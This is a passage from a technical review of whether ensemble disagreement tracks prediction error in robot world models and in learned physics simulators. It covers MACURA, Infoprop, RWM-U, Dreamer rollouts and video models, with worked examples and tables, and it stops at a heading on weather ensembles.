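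MACURA sets the threshold by taking the 95th percentile of the scores after the first step of many parallel rollouts, averaging it over the training rounds so far, and multiplying the result by a user-tuned factor. If every score were ten times too small, the threshold would be too, and the same rollouts would end at the same steps. MACURA can therefore work with disagreement of the wrong size as long as it ranks errors correctly. The same is true of two later methods. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) sets the threshold at a quantile of the uncertainty on the recorded data, and *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) sets it at the uncertainty observed at a chosen forecast step after a warm-up period.

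Frauenknecht and colleagues justify MACURA with a theorem. Let $\Delta$ be the largest total variation distance between the model's and the environment's predictions inside the trusted region. Over a rollout that stays in the region up to step $T$, the model overestimates a policy's value by at most

$$2r_{\max}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\,(t+1)\,\Delta$$

With rewards of at most 1, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\Delta=0.01$, the bound is 1.0 for a 10-step rollout, whose total reward is at most 9.6. For a 100-step rollout, the bound is 54 and the total reward is at most 63, so even small errors make the bound nearly useless over long rollouts. MACURA therefore stops every rollout after 10 steps. The theorem also requires a limit on the real error, which nobody can measure in states the robot has not visited, so MACURA uses disagreement instead.

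Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025) introduce Infoprop, a method that allows longer rollouts, in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They point out that picking a random ensemble member at each step adds the members' disagreement to the environment's own noise, so the simulated states spread out too much. Infoprop instead combines the members' predictions into one Gaussian, giving more weight to members with smaller variances, and removes the disagreement from the noise it simulates.

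It then measures how much information the model's errors have destroyed. Suppose the combined noise variance is $v$ and the variance of the members' means is $d$. Given one sampled prediction, the remaining variance in what the real environment would have done with the same random noise is

$$\frac{v\,d}{v+d}$$

If the members agree exactly, this is zero. For the delivery robot, it is about 1.6 on the dry floor and 9.5 on the oily one. It cannot exceed $v$, so even if $d$ were ten times larger on the oily floor, the result would only rise to about 10. This is enough to decide when to stop, but it doesn't measure the size of the error.

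Infoprop converts this variance into an entropy and applies two stopping rules to each number in the state. A rollout ends if the entropy at one step exceeds the 99th percentile of its values on recorded data, or if its running total exceeds 100 times the 1st percentile of those values. The second rule catches small errors that build up over many steps.

### Results and the assumptions behind them

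MACURA learned substantially faster than MBPO and another ensemble method on most of a standard set of simulated robots. However, MACURA explored by adding time-correlated noise to its actions, while the other two methods added none. MACURA did much worse on a simulated humanoid without this noise, so the noise may account for part of its lead. An experiment that changed only the disagreement score is a better test of that score. Frauenknecht and colleagues replaced it with a different ensemble uncertainty measure, and training on the humanoid diverged. They also mapped error and disagreement for a simulated pendulum, and both were low in the same places, close to the recorded data.

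Infoprop matched or beat MACURA on most of the simulated robots, with rollouts of up to 100 steps. For one dimension of a one-legged hopper's state, Infoprop's simulated values closely followed the recorded ones, while MBPO's and MACURA's included severe outliers. Training was unstable on the humanoid, which Frauenknecht and colleagues attribute mainly to the part of the algorithm that estimates long-term reward.

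The strongest hardware result comes from the Mini Wheelbot, a small unicycle robot with fast, unstable dynamics. *Learning to Race in Minutes* (2026) describes a policy that controls the motor torques directly to drive the robot around a fixed track as fast as possible. The researchers trained it on Infoprop rollouts, without a hand-built simulator. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026) report in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* that after 11 minutes of real driving, the policy substantially outperformed a nonlinear model predictive controller, which repeatedly optimises a short plan.

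The same position paper describes a safety filter that changes an action if simulated rollouts lead to a failure or into an uncertain region. The filter reduced failures during training by two orders of magnitude compared with methods that only limit the expected number of failures. It scales to robots too complex for filters with proofs of safety, but it does not provide rigorous guarantees.

Frauenknecht and colleagues state two assumptions that affect how far these results generalise. The first is that the networks have enough capacity to represent the real dynamics, which rules out approximation error. The second is that the ensemble is unbiased inside the trusted region, which rules out errors that all members share. Disagreement between ensemble members can't confirm either assumption. The evidence for the second is that simulated and real states looked alike in a toy problem and on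 the hopper.

The training loop also makes errors shared by all ensemble members less harmful. The Mini Wheelbot drives with the current policy, and the researchers add the new recordings to the data and retrain the model. If all members wrongly predict that a fast turn is safe, the robot tries the turn and the next model learns from the result. Planners that have to be right the first time and methods that learn only from old recordings cannot correct their models this way.

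### The ranking and size of RWM-U's disagreement

RWM-U, by Li, Krause and Hutter, learns only from previously recorded data. It trains policies for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, inside an ensemble of five models, and at every step it subtracts the standard deviation of the members' mean predictions from the reward. Li, Krause and Hutter describe this disagreement as a trust metric that follows the prediction error. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) tested this claim on the released model and on models rebuilt from the published design. Before training, the rebuilt version's losses and gradients matched the released code's exactly.

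The released data consist of ten 20-second episodes at 50 steps per second. Singh cut them into 20 non-overlapping trajectories of 400 steps. The model received the first 32 steps of each and predicted the other 368.

Over the first 100 predicted steps, or two seconds, the Spearman correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90. Errors usually grow during a rollout, so the number of steps so far also ranks them to some extent, but disagreement ranked them better. This was also true for ensembles that Singh trained and then tested on unseen episodes. Singh also compared disagreement with the size of the change that the model predicts at each step, which requires no ensemble. In a test on 70 shorter trajectories, the Pearson correlation with error was 0.68 for disagreement and 0.40 for the predicted change.

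Part of the correlation arises because some rollouts are harder than others from start to finish. Over all 368 steps, the Pearson correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.42 after Singh removed the average differences between rollouts and between forecast steps. Over the first 8 or 32 steps, there were too few data to show any correlation after this correction. Disagreement therefore identifies bad rollouts better than it identifies the moment when a rollout goes wrong. MACURA and Infoprop need to identify that moment, though they use different ensembles and Singh did not test them.

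The disagreement was far too small. Over 100 steps, only 4.6% of errors were within one standard deviation, compared with 68% for a calibrated Gaussian. The average error was 33 times the average spread, but would be 0.8 times the spread if the model were calibrated. Singh separates three causes of this gap.

### A shortfall at the first step

At the first predicted step, the model starts from the true state, so no error has accumulated. The released model's mean squared error at that step was still 174 times what its spread implied. The ratio was 7.6 for ensembles that Singh trained with the same design, and 2.6 for five models trained separately from start to finish.

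The formulas for correlated errors give a rough conversion from these ratios to correlations between the members' errors. For five members, a ratio of 2.6 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7, 7.6 to about 0.9, and 174 to about 0.99. These correlations count noise that no model could predict as shared error. Training the members separately therefore helps, but they still share most of their error, as one would expect if limited data and regularisation bias every network in the same direction.

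### Members that share most of their network

RWM-U's five ensemble members are small heads on one shared trunk, which summarises the robot's recent history. Every head receives the same summary, so their predictions can differ only in how the heads process it. Each member shares 89% of its parameters with the other four.

On four trajectories from two unseen episodes, training separate models instead of heads on a shared trunk halved the ratio of error to spread at 100 steps, from 10.5 to 5.2, and raised coverage from 8% to 15%. About 70% of the improvement came from a larger spread and the rest from more accurate predictions. In a larger test on all ten episodes, which compared three separate models with five heads on one trunk, the ratio improved by a similar factor of 1.8. The separate models also had 3.5 times as many parameters and saw the data in different orders, so sharing a trunk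 may not account for all the difference.

### Feeding every member the same prediction

When RWM-U's released code tests long predictions, it averages the five ensemble members' predictions after each step and gives all five that average as their next input. This keeps their differences from accumulating, so the spread at step 100 measures only how much they disagree about that step.

To see how large the effect can be, suppose a robot stands still but five ensemble members predict that it drifts forward by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 mm per step. The table gives the error of their average prediction and the spread of their predictions.

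| Prediction | Error (mm) | Spread (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 step | 3 | 1.4 |
| After 100 steps, all members fed the average | 300 | 1.4 |
| After 100 steps, each member fed its own predictions | 300 | 141 |

When the models are rolled out separately, the spread of their predictions grows with the error, but it is still only about half the error, the same ratio as after one step.

Singh found a similar pattern in the real ensembles. This table shows one-standard-deviation coverage over 100 steps, where the target is 68%.

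| Ensemble of five | Trajectories | Fed the average | Fed their own predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 20 | 4.6% | 33% |
| Singh's models, shared trunk | 4 | 8% | 46% |
| Singh's models, trained separately | 4 | 15% | 60% |

The last two rows come from only four trajectories. In the larger test on all ten episodes, coverage with separate rollouts reached 42% for ensembles with a shared trunk and 48% for ensembles whose members were trained separately. Separate rollouts therefore close much of the gap, especially with separate training, but coverage usually remains well below the target.

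This problem matters less for RWM-U's reward penalty than for long-range forecasts. As Singh reads the theory behind MOPO, the penalty only has to reflect the error that the model adds at each step, not the accumulated error. Singh also did not test the kind of rollout that RWM-U uses to train its policies, in which one ensemble member predicts each simulated robot's path.

### Variance outputs that shrink to zero

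Each RWM-U member also outputs a variance, which its developers read as a sign that the environment has little randomness. Singh traces the low values to the loss. RWM-U's code draws a random sample from the predicted Gaussian and penalises its squared distance from the true outcome $y$. On average, this equals

$$(\mu-y)^2+\sigma^2$$

The released design's loss is lowest at $\sigma=0$, however noisy the environment is. PETS's loss prevents this. In a test on artificial data with known noise, the released design learned a standard deviation about 1/22 of the true value. With a PETS-type loss, the typical learned standard deviation was nearly right, but it changed only weakly with the noise.

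RWM-U does not use these variances in its penalty, so the flaw doesn't affect the disagreement results directly. But a penalty like MOPO's, which relies on the variance outputs, would shrink almost to zero with this loss. The mistake seems rare. Singh examined ten public code repositories with the same kind of variance output and found the faulty loss in one, as an optional setting.

### Rescaling the spread

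Multiplying the spread by a constant might correct it. Singh chose the constant using nine of the ten episodes, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until each episode had been the test. The table shows coverage for the released model.

| Steps predicted | No multiplier | Multiplier from step 1 | Separate multiplier for each horizon | Same, two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
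| 1 | 16% | 69% | 69% | 86% |
| 8 | 10% | 51% | 68% | 85% |
| 32 | 7% | 37% | 68% | 85% |
| 100 | 4.6% | 27% | 68% | 84% |
| 368 | 3.6% | 21% | 68% | 84% |

A single multiplier works only at the horizon where Singh fitted it, because the error grows faster than the spread. A separate multiplier for each horizon restores one-standard-deviation coverage. Two-standard-deviation coverage still falls short of the expected 95%, because very large errors, which matter most for a safety check, are more common than in a Gaussian.

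The multipliers may also work less well on new data. No record shows which episodes the released model was trained on, so they may include all ten. Singh tested models that had not been trained on the test episodes, and the rescaled coverage was acceptable in only 72 of 180 combinations of multiplier, test data and horizon. Pooled coverage at 100 steps was still 67%, because intervals that were too wide in some cases offset intervals that were too narrow in others. Multipliers fitted to one model also failed on another.

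### Thresholds, penalties and guarantees

Singh's ranking result supports discarding rollouts whose disagreement exceeds a threshold, because a threshold set from the disagreement scores adjusts to their size.

Using the spread as a reward penalty requires somewhat more than correct ranking. If the spread is always eight times too small, a penalty weight eight times larger corrects it, but no single weight works if the spread is eight times too small in some states and thirty times too small in others, because the penalty would be too weak where the model is worst. Singh found that correcting the spread for each horizon did not change the order of the total penalties, which suggests that the error in scale matters little for reward penalties. However, Singh did not train any policies, so the effect on a robot's behaviour is unknown.

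Experiments by Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl (2024), in *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, suggest that the scale of an uncertainty estimate can matter when it is used as a penalty. They trained hopper policies with a MOPO-style penalty on three kinds of model. On one dataset, the models ranked the same by one-step calibration as by the quality of the policies they produced, though with only three models this would happen by chance one time in six. Their ensemble's uncertainty was too large, the opposite of what Singh found, because they added the members' disagreement to predicted variances that already matched each member's error.

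An uncertainty estimate can guarantee a bound on the error only if its scale is right. If the released model's spread implied an uncertainty of 1 cm after 100 steps, the interval would have to extend 31 cm on each side to contain 68% of the errors, and further to contain nearly all of them. Rescaling can supply such an interval only for new episodes that resemble those used to fit the multipliers, and Singh's episodes all come from one robot walking on flat ground with one gait. A policy trained inside the model may take the robot into quite different states, and disagreement can rank errors less well for policies that exploit the model.

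## Long rollouts and latent world models

RWM-U's ensemble members usually disagreed more when its predictions for the four-legged robot were wrong. World models that learn from camera images can fail without this rise in disagreement. The rollout can wrongly show the robot recovering from an unfamiliar situation, after which the ensemble members agree about what it will do next in the rollout.

### New errors and old ones

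During a rollout, the model predicts from its own last output $\hat x_t$, while the robot is really in state $x_t$. Write $\hat F$ for the model and $F$ for the real dynamics, both under the same action. The error after the next step is

$$\hat x_{t+1}-x_{t+1} = \underbrace{\hat F(\hat x_t)-F(\hat x_t)}_{\text{new error}} + \underbrace{F(\hat x_t)-F(x_t)}_{\text{old error, carried forward}}$$

Disagreement at $\hat x_t$ can only indicate the new error, because the ensemble members never receive $x_t$.

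Suppose the delivery robot drives along a corridor whose floor slopes away on both sides. Within 30 cm of the centre line, where all the recordings were made, its steering halves the distance to the line at every step. Farther out, the robot slides 10 cm outwards at every step. Five ensemble members predict that each step multiplies the distance by 0.4, 0.45, 0.5, 0.55 and 0.6, and the rollout follows their average. The robot starts 40 cm from the line. The table gives distances in centimetres.

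| Step | Real distance | Imagined distance | New error | Total error | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 60 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 70 | 5 | 0 | 65 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 80 | 2.5 | 0 | 78 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 90 | 1.3 | 0 | 89 | 0.2 |

After the first step the model makes no new errors. Its average prediction is exactly right for a robot 20 cm from the line, so the ensemble members should agree, even though the real robot is 50 cm from the line and still sliding.

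Running the members separately widened RWM-U's spread, but it would not solve the problem here, because the members' spread would still fall to 1.0 cm by step 5. Adding up the spreads would not solve it either, because the total never reaches 5.7 cm, however long the robot slides.

*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) analyses how errors grow in latent rollouts. Suppose the model's one-step error is at most $\epsilon$ everywhere, and its predictions from two states are never more than $L$ times as far apart as the states themselves. The error after $k$ steps is then at most

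$$\epsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{k-1})$$

Over 50 steps this is $50\epsilon$ for $L=1$, about $1{,}164\epsilon$ for $L=1.1$, and less than $2\epsilon$ for $L=0.5$. The average model in the corridor has $L=0.5$, but this doesn't guarantee a small error, because $\epsilon$ must also bound the model's one-step error at the robot's real positions, where it rises from 30 to 50 cm. The rollout leaves those positions after its first step, so the ensemble's later disagreement provides no information about them.

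### How Dreamer imagines

Dreamer is a family of algorithms that learn to control a robot from images by training a policy inside a latent world model. Most versions use a recurrent state-space model (RSSM), whose latent state combines a memory of the past with a random component. While the robot acts, an encoder updates the random component from each new image. A rollout has no new images, so a transition network predicts the random component from the previous latent state and action.

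Training adjusts the transition network so that its predictions match the states the encoder computes from real images. The network therefore learns to predict only states the robot has reached. This might make it predict familiar states even when the real robot is heading towards unfamiliar ones.

### Disagreement and error over 50 steps

Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, tested whether disagreement increases with error in these rollouts. They trained Dreamer on four simulated tasks (a pole on a cart, a cheetah, a hopper and a walker), using five random seeds per task and two kinds of RSSM, one with Gaussian and one with categorical latent states. For each RSSM, they also trained five separate networks to predict its next latent state. They used these networks only to compute disagreement, with the same method as MACURA, and not to produce the rollout.

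For each trained model, they generated 50-step rollouts from 1,000 random starting states. From the states in these rollouts, they chose the ten with the lowest disagreement as familiar starts and the ten with the highest as unfamiliar starts. They then ran ten new 50-step rollouts from each.

Latent states have no physical units, so the researchers added a decoder that predicts the robot's body positions from the latent state. They also ran each rollout's actions in the simulator and measured the average distance between the predicted and true positions. The decoder hardly affected how well Dreamer learned. As a control, they used a real image to correct the latent state before every prediction. These corrected rollouts stayed accurate when they began from familiar states, so a poor decoder can't explain the error growth in the uncorrected ones.

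Without the images, the physical error grew from both familiar and unfamiliar starts. Disagreement stayed low from familiar starts. From unfamiliar starts, it began high but soon fell to the same low level, while the error kept growing. The results were similar for both kinds of RSSM.

The way Berger and colleagues chose the starts may account for some of that fall. States picked for the most extreme disagreement tend to be followed by less extreme ones. But this doesn't explain why disagreement stayed low from familiar starts as the errors grew.

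The rollouts without images also systematically overestimated reward, while the corrected ones predicted it accurately. Berger and colleagues compared the predicted rewards with those that the same actions earned in the simulator, using all 1,000 random starts for each model. Dreamer trains its policy on rollouts without images, so the policy learns from the inflated rewards.

### The attractor account

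Berger and colleagues propose that these results come from an attractor effect, in which the RSSM draws rollouts towards well-supported regions of the latent space whatever the real robot is doing. In their tasks these regions seem to correspond to successful behaviour, which would explain the excess reward. Model exploitation could also explain it, because Dreamer had trained the policy to maximise predicted reward in the same model.

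Berger and colleagues measured the errors, disagreement and rewards, but inferred the attractor from plots. For the best training run on each task, they projected the latent states onto a plane and drew arrows showing the typical one-step movement in each area. A rollout from an unfamiliar start joined the main flow of arrows. In a similar plot for Infoprop's ensemble, which predicts physical states, the rollout became unstable instead. Berger and colleagues saw the same pattern on the other tasks, but call it an observation and not a definitive finding.

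The policy may contribute to the pull. It chose the actions in these rollouts, and a policy that has learned to run well will steer a stumbling robot back to its usual gait. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, started 48 rollouts from familiar states and used random actions instead of a policy's. Over 40 steps, the imagined states moved well outside the robot's experience. Both results are consistent with an attractor that depends partly on the policy.

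Distances in latent space also don't settle the question. *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models* (2026) reports that imagined states drift until they are about as far from the true latent state as two unrelated states are from each other. However, the paper also describes the imagined states as far from the states the encoder produces, whereas an attractor would keep them close to those states.

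Wen and colleagues also measured how disagreement in a latent ensemble changes when random actions replace the correct ones during a rollout. The table gives the disagreement under random actions divided by the disagreement under the correct ones, so 1 means no change. Crafter is a video game, and the other tasks involve simulated robots.

| World model | Walker | Cheetah | Pendulum | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
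| DreamerV3 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 0.91 | 1.01 |
| R2-Dreamer | 1.33 | 1.04 | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| EMERALD | 1.53 | 1.72 | 1.34 | 1.01 |
| OC-STORM | 4.18 | 2.18 | 0.86 | 1.35 |

Ensemble disagreement barely changed in DreamerV3, which uses an RSSM. In OC-STORM, which uses a transformer, it rose sharply on two tasks but fell slightly on the pendulum. These figures do not include prediction error, and Wen and colleagues used the ensembles as baselines for their own trained trust signal, so they may have tuned them less. Still, the results suggest that the weakness Berger and colleagues found does not affect all latent models.

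### An obstacle that fades from the rollout

A rollout can also lose one important object while the rest of the scene stays plausible. In *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated car that plans with RSSM rollouts of up to 15 steps. They trained a small classifier to detect from the latent state whether an obstacle was ahead, then tested it on 200 driving sequences, half of them with an obstacle. Its AUROC was 0.85 on states updated from the camera, 0.79 after one imagined step and 0.71 after 15.

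The model's five prediction heads disagreed about as much with an obstacle as without one. Using their disagreement to detect obstacles gave an AUROC of 0.52 after one step and 0.51 after 15. The car avoided all 28 obstacles when the planner received their coordinates, but it avoided none on a test route where the planner did not receive them.

Kwon and colleagues trained only one world model and call the work a case study. They trained the classifier on camera-updated states, so it may work less well on imagined states even when those states still contain the information. The planner also slightly rewarded plans for disagreement, to encourage exploration, so more disagreement would not have made the car more cautious. The result is still an example of the shared errors described earlier, because all five heads lose the obstacle in the same way.

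### Ranking errors under familiar and random actions

Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, runs the same actions for five steps in a simulator and in a latent model, then compares the effects. For the simulated cheetah, Vakalis compares the effects on torso speed, which a linear readout estimates from the latent state. Before judging a model's predictions, Vakalis checks that the readout recovers the current speed from real observations and detects the real effects of the actions.

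Vakalis's main test of disagreement used PreJEPA, in which a predictor works on the features from a frozen image encoder. The five predictors tested shared one encoder but started from different random weights. Under actions like the trained policy's, the Spearman correlation between their disagreement and the error in the predicted features was 0.678, with a 95% interval from 0.635 to 0.719. Under random actions it was 0.027, with an interval from −0.029 to 0.080, so disagreement gave no detectable information about which predictions were worse. In a further experiment that varied the starting situation and the later actions separately, disagreement ranked the errors less accurately as either moved away from what the policy normally encounters.

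Even the correlation of 0.678 does not mean that the predictors are good enough for planning. Vakalis scores predicted effects with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predicting no effect and negative for anything worse. The readout scored about 0.39 when applied to the real outcomes, but only between −0.005 and 0.064 when applied to the five predictors' outcomes. The predictors' disagreement therefore ranked the errors fairly well even though all five missed most of what the actions did to the cheetah's speed. The error measure also misses anything the shared encoder discards, because it compares predicted features with the encoder's features of the real outcome.

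Three versions of LeWorldModel, which learns from video without a reward signal, did worse on the cheetah, with scores between −6.3 and −3.4. Their features as a whole changed in nearly the right direction, but the component that determines speed moved almost at right angles to the true change and was 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. A disagreement score that averages over all features may therefore give little weight to the component that matters for the task.

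Vakalis also looked for an attractor in PreJEPA. The predictions for different actions ended closer together than the real outcomes did and moved towards the training data, as they would with an attractor. But the results did not meet the full criterion Vakalis had set in advance, and Vakalis does not attribute them to an attractor.

### Adding distance from the data

If disagreement misses errors far from the training data, one could add a score for that distance. Vakalis converted disagreement to a percentile, then averaged the two with equal weight. In PreJEPA this raised the overall rank correlation with error by 0.024. Vakalis then applied the same formula, unchanged, to three new runs each of LeWorldModel and TD-MPC2, a latent model trained on the task's rewards. The table gives the Spearman correlation with error.

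| Score | TD-MPC2 | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 0.776 | 0.417 |
| Distance from the data | 0.521 | 0.140 |
| Equal-weight average | 0.756 | 0.388 |

In both families, the average of disagreement and distance ranked errors slightly worse than disagreement alone, and the 95% intervals for the difference excluded zero. Distance was a much weaker signal than disagreement, so giving it half the weight probably worsened the ranking. Giving it less weight might have helped.

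These correlations cover a mix of familiar and unfamiliar starts and actions, so they are not directly comparable with PreJEPA's 0.678 and 0.027, which each cover one kind of action. Vakalis stresses that the transfer test covers one task and one formula and does not measure calibration or the quality of the resulting plans. Vakalis surveyed 32 systems from 13 families, and only the five PreJEPA predictors met all the original criteria. Vakalis did not test how well DreamerV3 predicts the effects of actions, so the study does not directly confirm or contradict the RSSM results.

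### Comparing plans and stopping rollouts

The two studies are compatible because Vakalis compared rollouts at the same length of five steps, while Berger and colleagues tracked averages over 50 steps. Disagreement can rank errors correctly at every step and still shrink as the errors grow. If the robot in the corridor starts 60 cm from the line instead of 40, its error at step 5 is 108 cm instead of 89, and the spread is 0.27 cm instead of 0.18. The worse rollout has the larger spread, although both spreads have fallen by more than 90% since the first step.

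A planner that compares plans of equal length can use such a ranking if it holds for the actions being compared. It may not hold, because a planner tries many actions that the trained policy would not choose, and PreJEPA's disagreement was uninformative under random actions. Correlations across different situations also don't show that disagreement can rank plans that start from the same state.

MACURA's rule for stopping a rollout works only if disagreement rises when the rollout's predictions go wrong. In Berger and colleagues' RSSMs, a disagreement threshold might detect an unfamiliar start within the first few steps, but it would let rollouts from familiar starts continue while their errors grew. The experiment can't show how many unfamiliar starts a threshold would miss, because Berger and colleagues used disagreement itself to decide which starts were unfamiliar.

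Neither study shows that disagreement bounds the error of a whole trajectory, as a safety guarantee would require. The RSSM results are evidence against a simple bound, because the same low disagreement occurred with small errors early in a rollout and large errors later. Multiplying disagreement by a constant large enough to cover the error at step 50 would greatly overestimate the error at step 1. Using a separate multiplier for each step, as Singh does for RWM-U, would help only on trajectories like those used to fit the multipliers.

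### Video world models

Video world models generate the future camera images themselves. They often have billions of parameters, so an ensemble of them takes a lot of compute, and researchers have looked for uncertainty estimates that need only one model. In *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025) added a small network that estimates the probability that the error in each patch of a generated video is below a threshold. They trained it with losses that are lowest when these probabilities are correct.

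On test videos of a robot arm, the probabilities were well calibrated but ranked errors only weakly. Confidence should have a strong negative correlation with error, but the correlation was only −0.373 for a version with one fixed threshold and −0.172 for a version that accepts any threshold. RWM-U, by contrast, ranked errors well but had the wrong scale.

Mei and colleagues also recorded 50 trajectories on a real robot with new backgrounds, lighting, clutter, target objects or gripper attachments. In the examples they show, the network marked the wrongly generated regions as uncertain. Most of these changes affect how the scene looks, not how the robot moves, so they don't test unfamiliar physics. The theoretical guarantee of calibration holds only for data like the training data. Mei and colleagues warn that over long videos the method can lose track of which patches were uncertain, because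 the model's input includes only a limited history. The model could then treat an earlier mistake as a real part of the scene.

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, report more encouraging results for a 350-million-parameter model they trained on 200 simulated tasks. One of their three signals measures how much the predicted next states vary when the same model is run several times with different random noise. Another measures how far a predicted latent state moves when it is decoded into an image and encoded again. They divide the signals by the amount of motion in the scene, because fast motion raises them even when the prediction is good. On 9,000 held-out sequences, all three signals rose with the real rollout error.

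Variation between runs of one model differs from disagreement between independently trained models. If the model is confidently wrong, every run can make the same mistake. Hansen and Wang describe a case where this could happen. Given an unfamiliar maze, the encoder and decoder can put the robot and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from the training data. All later predictions then start from the wrong maze. The re-encoding signal is meant to catch such cases, but a wrong maze that is familiar might also pass that check.

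Hansen and Wang used their signals to choose which new data to collect, and 50 real trajectories were enough to adapt the model to an unseen environment. *ConfAL-WM* (2026) uses a trained confidence estimate for a similar purpose. When choosing data, as with Krogh and Vedelsby's method, a missed error only slows learning. Using the signals as a safety check would need stronger evidence than Hansen and Wang's test provides, because the test used sequences of only 24 frames (1.6 seconds of video) from tasks in the training set.

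## Evidence from learned simulators in chemistry, engineering and weather

Chemists, car designers and weather forecasters also use neural networks to predict physical systems, often in place of slow physics calculations. These networks usually don't take an agent's actions as input, so they are not full world models, but their ensembles can fail in the same ways. They are also easier to test far from the training data. A chemist can check the network's prediction for any arrangement of atoms by running the slow calculation, whereas a similar test on a robot might damage it.

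### Stretched and compressed carbon crystals

An interatomic potential predicts the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the force on each atom. A program can use the forces to move the atoms a tiny step, then repeat, much like a world model's rollout. Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues trained neural network potentials on about 4,300 arrangements of carbon atoms in diamond, graphite and graphene for *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (2025). The energies and forces taken as correct came from density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical calculation.

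The researchers built four ensembles of 100 members each. Depending on the ensemble, the members differed in their starting weights, their resampled data, the units that dropout switched off, or the point in a single training run when they were saved. The researchers then stretched and compressed each crystal evenly and compared the predicted energies with those from DFT.

As the crystals moved outside the range of the training data, the spread rose a little, but more slowly than the error. Further out, the spread levelled off or fell while the error kept growing. This happened with all four ensembles and all three materials, although for graphene and graphite only when the researchers changed the spacing by up to 20% instead of 10%. The ensembles had 100 members, so a shortage of members can't explain this.

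A spread that falls as the error grows is worse for a safety check than one that stays flat. Suppose the spread is 5 units at moderate compression and 3 at extreme compression. A threshold of 4 would reject the moderate case and accept the extreme one, where the error is larger. Rescaling the spread can't fix this, because the moderate case would still have the larger spread.

Diamond was the worst case. Most of the true energies fell outside one standard deviation, and when the crystal stretched, the predicted energy flattened instead of rising. The training data included 759 arrangements of diamond, but the surroundings of each atom in the evenly stretched crystal hardly overlapped with those in training. An input can be unfamiliar to a network even when the training data contain many examples of the same general kind.

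The spread levelled off partly because the networks use the hyperbolic tangent as their activation function. Its output always lies between −1 and 1, so each trained network's prediction for an atom has a maximum and a minimum, which also limits how far the members can disagree. The real energy has no such limit as the atoms are pushed together. But this doesn't explain why the spread fell. Kurniawan and colleagues found that the activations were close to their limits under extreme compression, as expected if saturation caused the fall, but also around the crystal's normal spacing. Ensembles of SchNet, a graph neural network, were also overconfident outside the training range, and in some cases their spread levelled off too.

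These results are compatible with those of Tolloso and colleagues, whose ensembles ranked errors better on unfamiliar arrangements of atoms than on familiar ones. Their test energies began just above the training range, where the spread of the carbon ensembles was also still rising. The carbon results show that the spread can fall as errors grow, but they come from one element and one dataset, so they don't show how common this is.

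### Car bodies, wings and crashes

Engineers train networks called surrogates to replace simulations of airflow or crashes. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) trained an ensemble of five surrogates on 3,252 simulated cars with sloping "fastback" rears. The networks predict the air pressure and three components of friction at each point on a car's surface. The simulations are deterministic, so environmental noise does not contribute to the errors.

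They tested the ensemble on 100 new fastbacks, 100 notchbacks, which have a similar overall shape, and 100 estate cars, which have a much blunter rear. The table gives the error and spread for pressure relative to their values on fastbacks. AUROC measures how well the average spread separates each unfamiliar body style from fastbacks, and coverage is the share of true values that fall within intervals meant to contain 95% of them.

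| Body style | Error | Spread | AUROC | Coverage | Coverage after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastback | 1 | 1 | – | 68% | 95% |
| Notchback | 1.04 | 1.01 | 0.56 | 66% | 95% |
| Estate | 1.35 | 1.11 | 0.88 | 67% | 95% |

The ensemble detected most estate cars, but its pressure error grew by 35% from fastbacks to estates, while its pressure spread grew by only 11%. A multiplier that corrected the pressure spread for fastbacks would leave it about 18% too small for estates. Coverage after rescaling still looks almost perfect because it is averaged over pressure and the three friction outputs, and the relative errors of the friction outputs grew by only 5 to 13%.

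The ensemble ranked errors within each car about equally well on all three body styles, with Spearman correlations of 0.55 to 0.56. A Gaussian process attached to a network did better, at 0.71 to 0.73, and its intervals were closer to the right size before rescaling. But the Gaussian process's own standard deviation was about a tenth of the total, and most of the rest came from a learned estimate of the remaining error. For both this method and Monte Carlo dropout, the spread also grew less than the error on estates, and both detected estates less reliably than the ensemble did.

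Designers often care more about a car's total drag than about the pressure at each point. One way to estimate the uncertainty in drag is to assume that the errors at different points are independent, so that they largely cancel. Another is to compute the drag from each ensemble member's whole prediction and take the spread of the results. The second method gave an uncertainty 15 to 22 times larger, because each member tends to deviate in the same direction over large parts of the car. A planner that adds up rewards over a rollout would similarly underestimate its uncertainty if it treated the errors at different steps as independent.

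Tangsali and colleagues' other two tests compared the Gaussian process with dropout but did not include an ensemble. One used wing sections, with training data covering angles to the airflow from about −2.5° to 12.5° and test data extending up to 2.5° beyond each end. After the uncertainties were rescaled on familiar angles, the typical error outside the training range was 4.7 times the stated uncertainty for the Gaussian process and 2.0 times for dropout. Dropout's lower ratio is partly misleading because its predictions were already poor at familiar angles and had less room to get worse.

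The other test simulated car crashes with different thicknesses of metal. In two of the seven test runs, the car's structure mainly rebounded, and the Gaussian process's error was 3.5 times as large as in the other five, but its uncertainty was almost the same. These two designs lay within the range of thicknesses used in training, so even a perfect measure of distance from the data might not have given a warning. Seven runs are too few to show how often this happens.

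### How forecasters judge an ensemble

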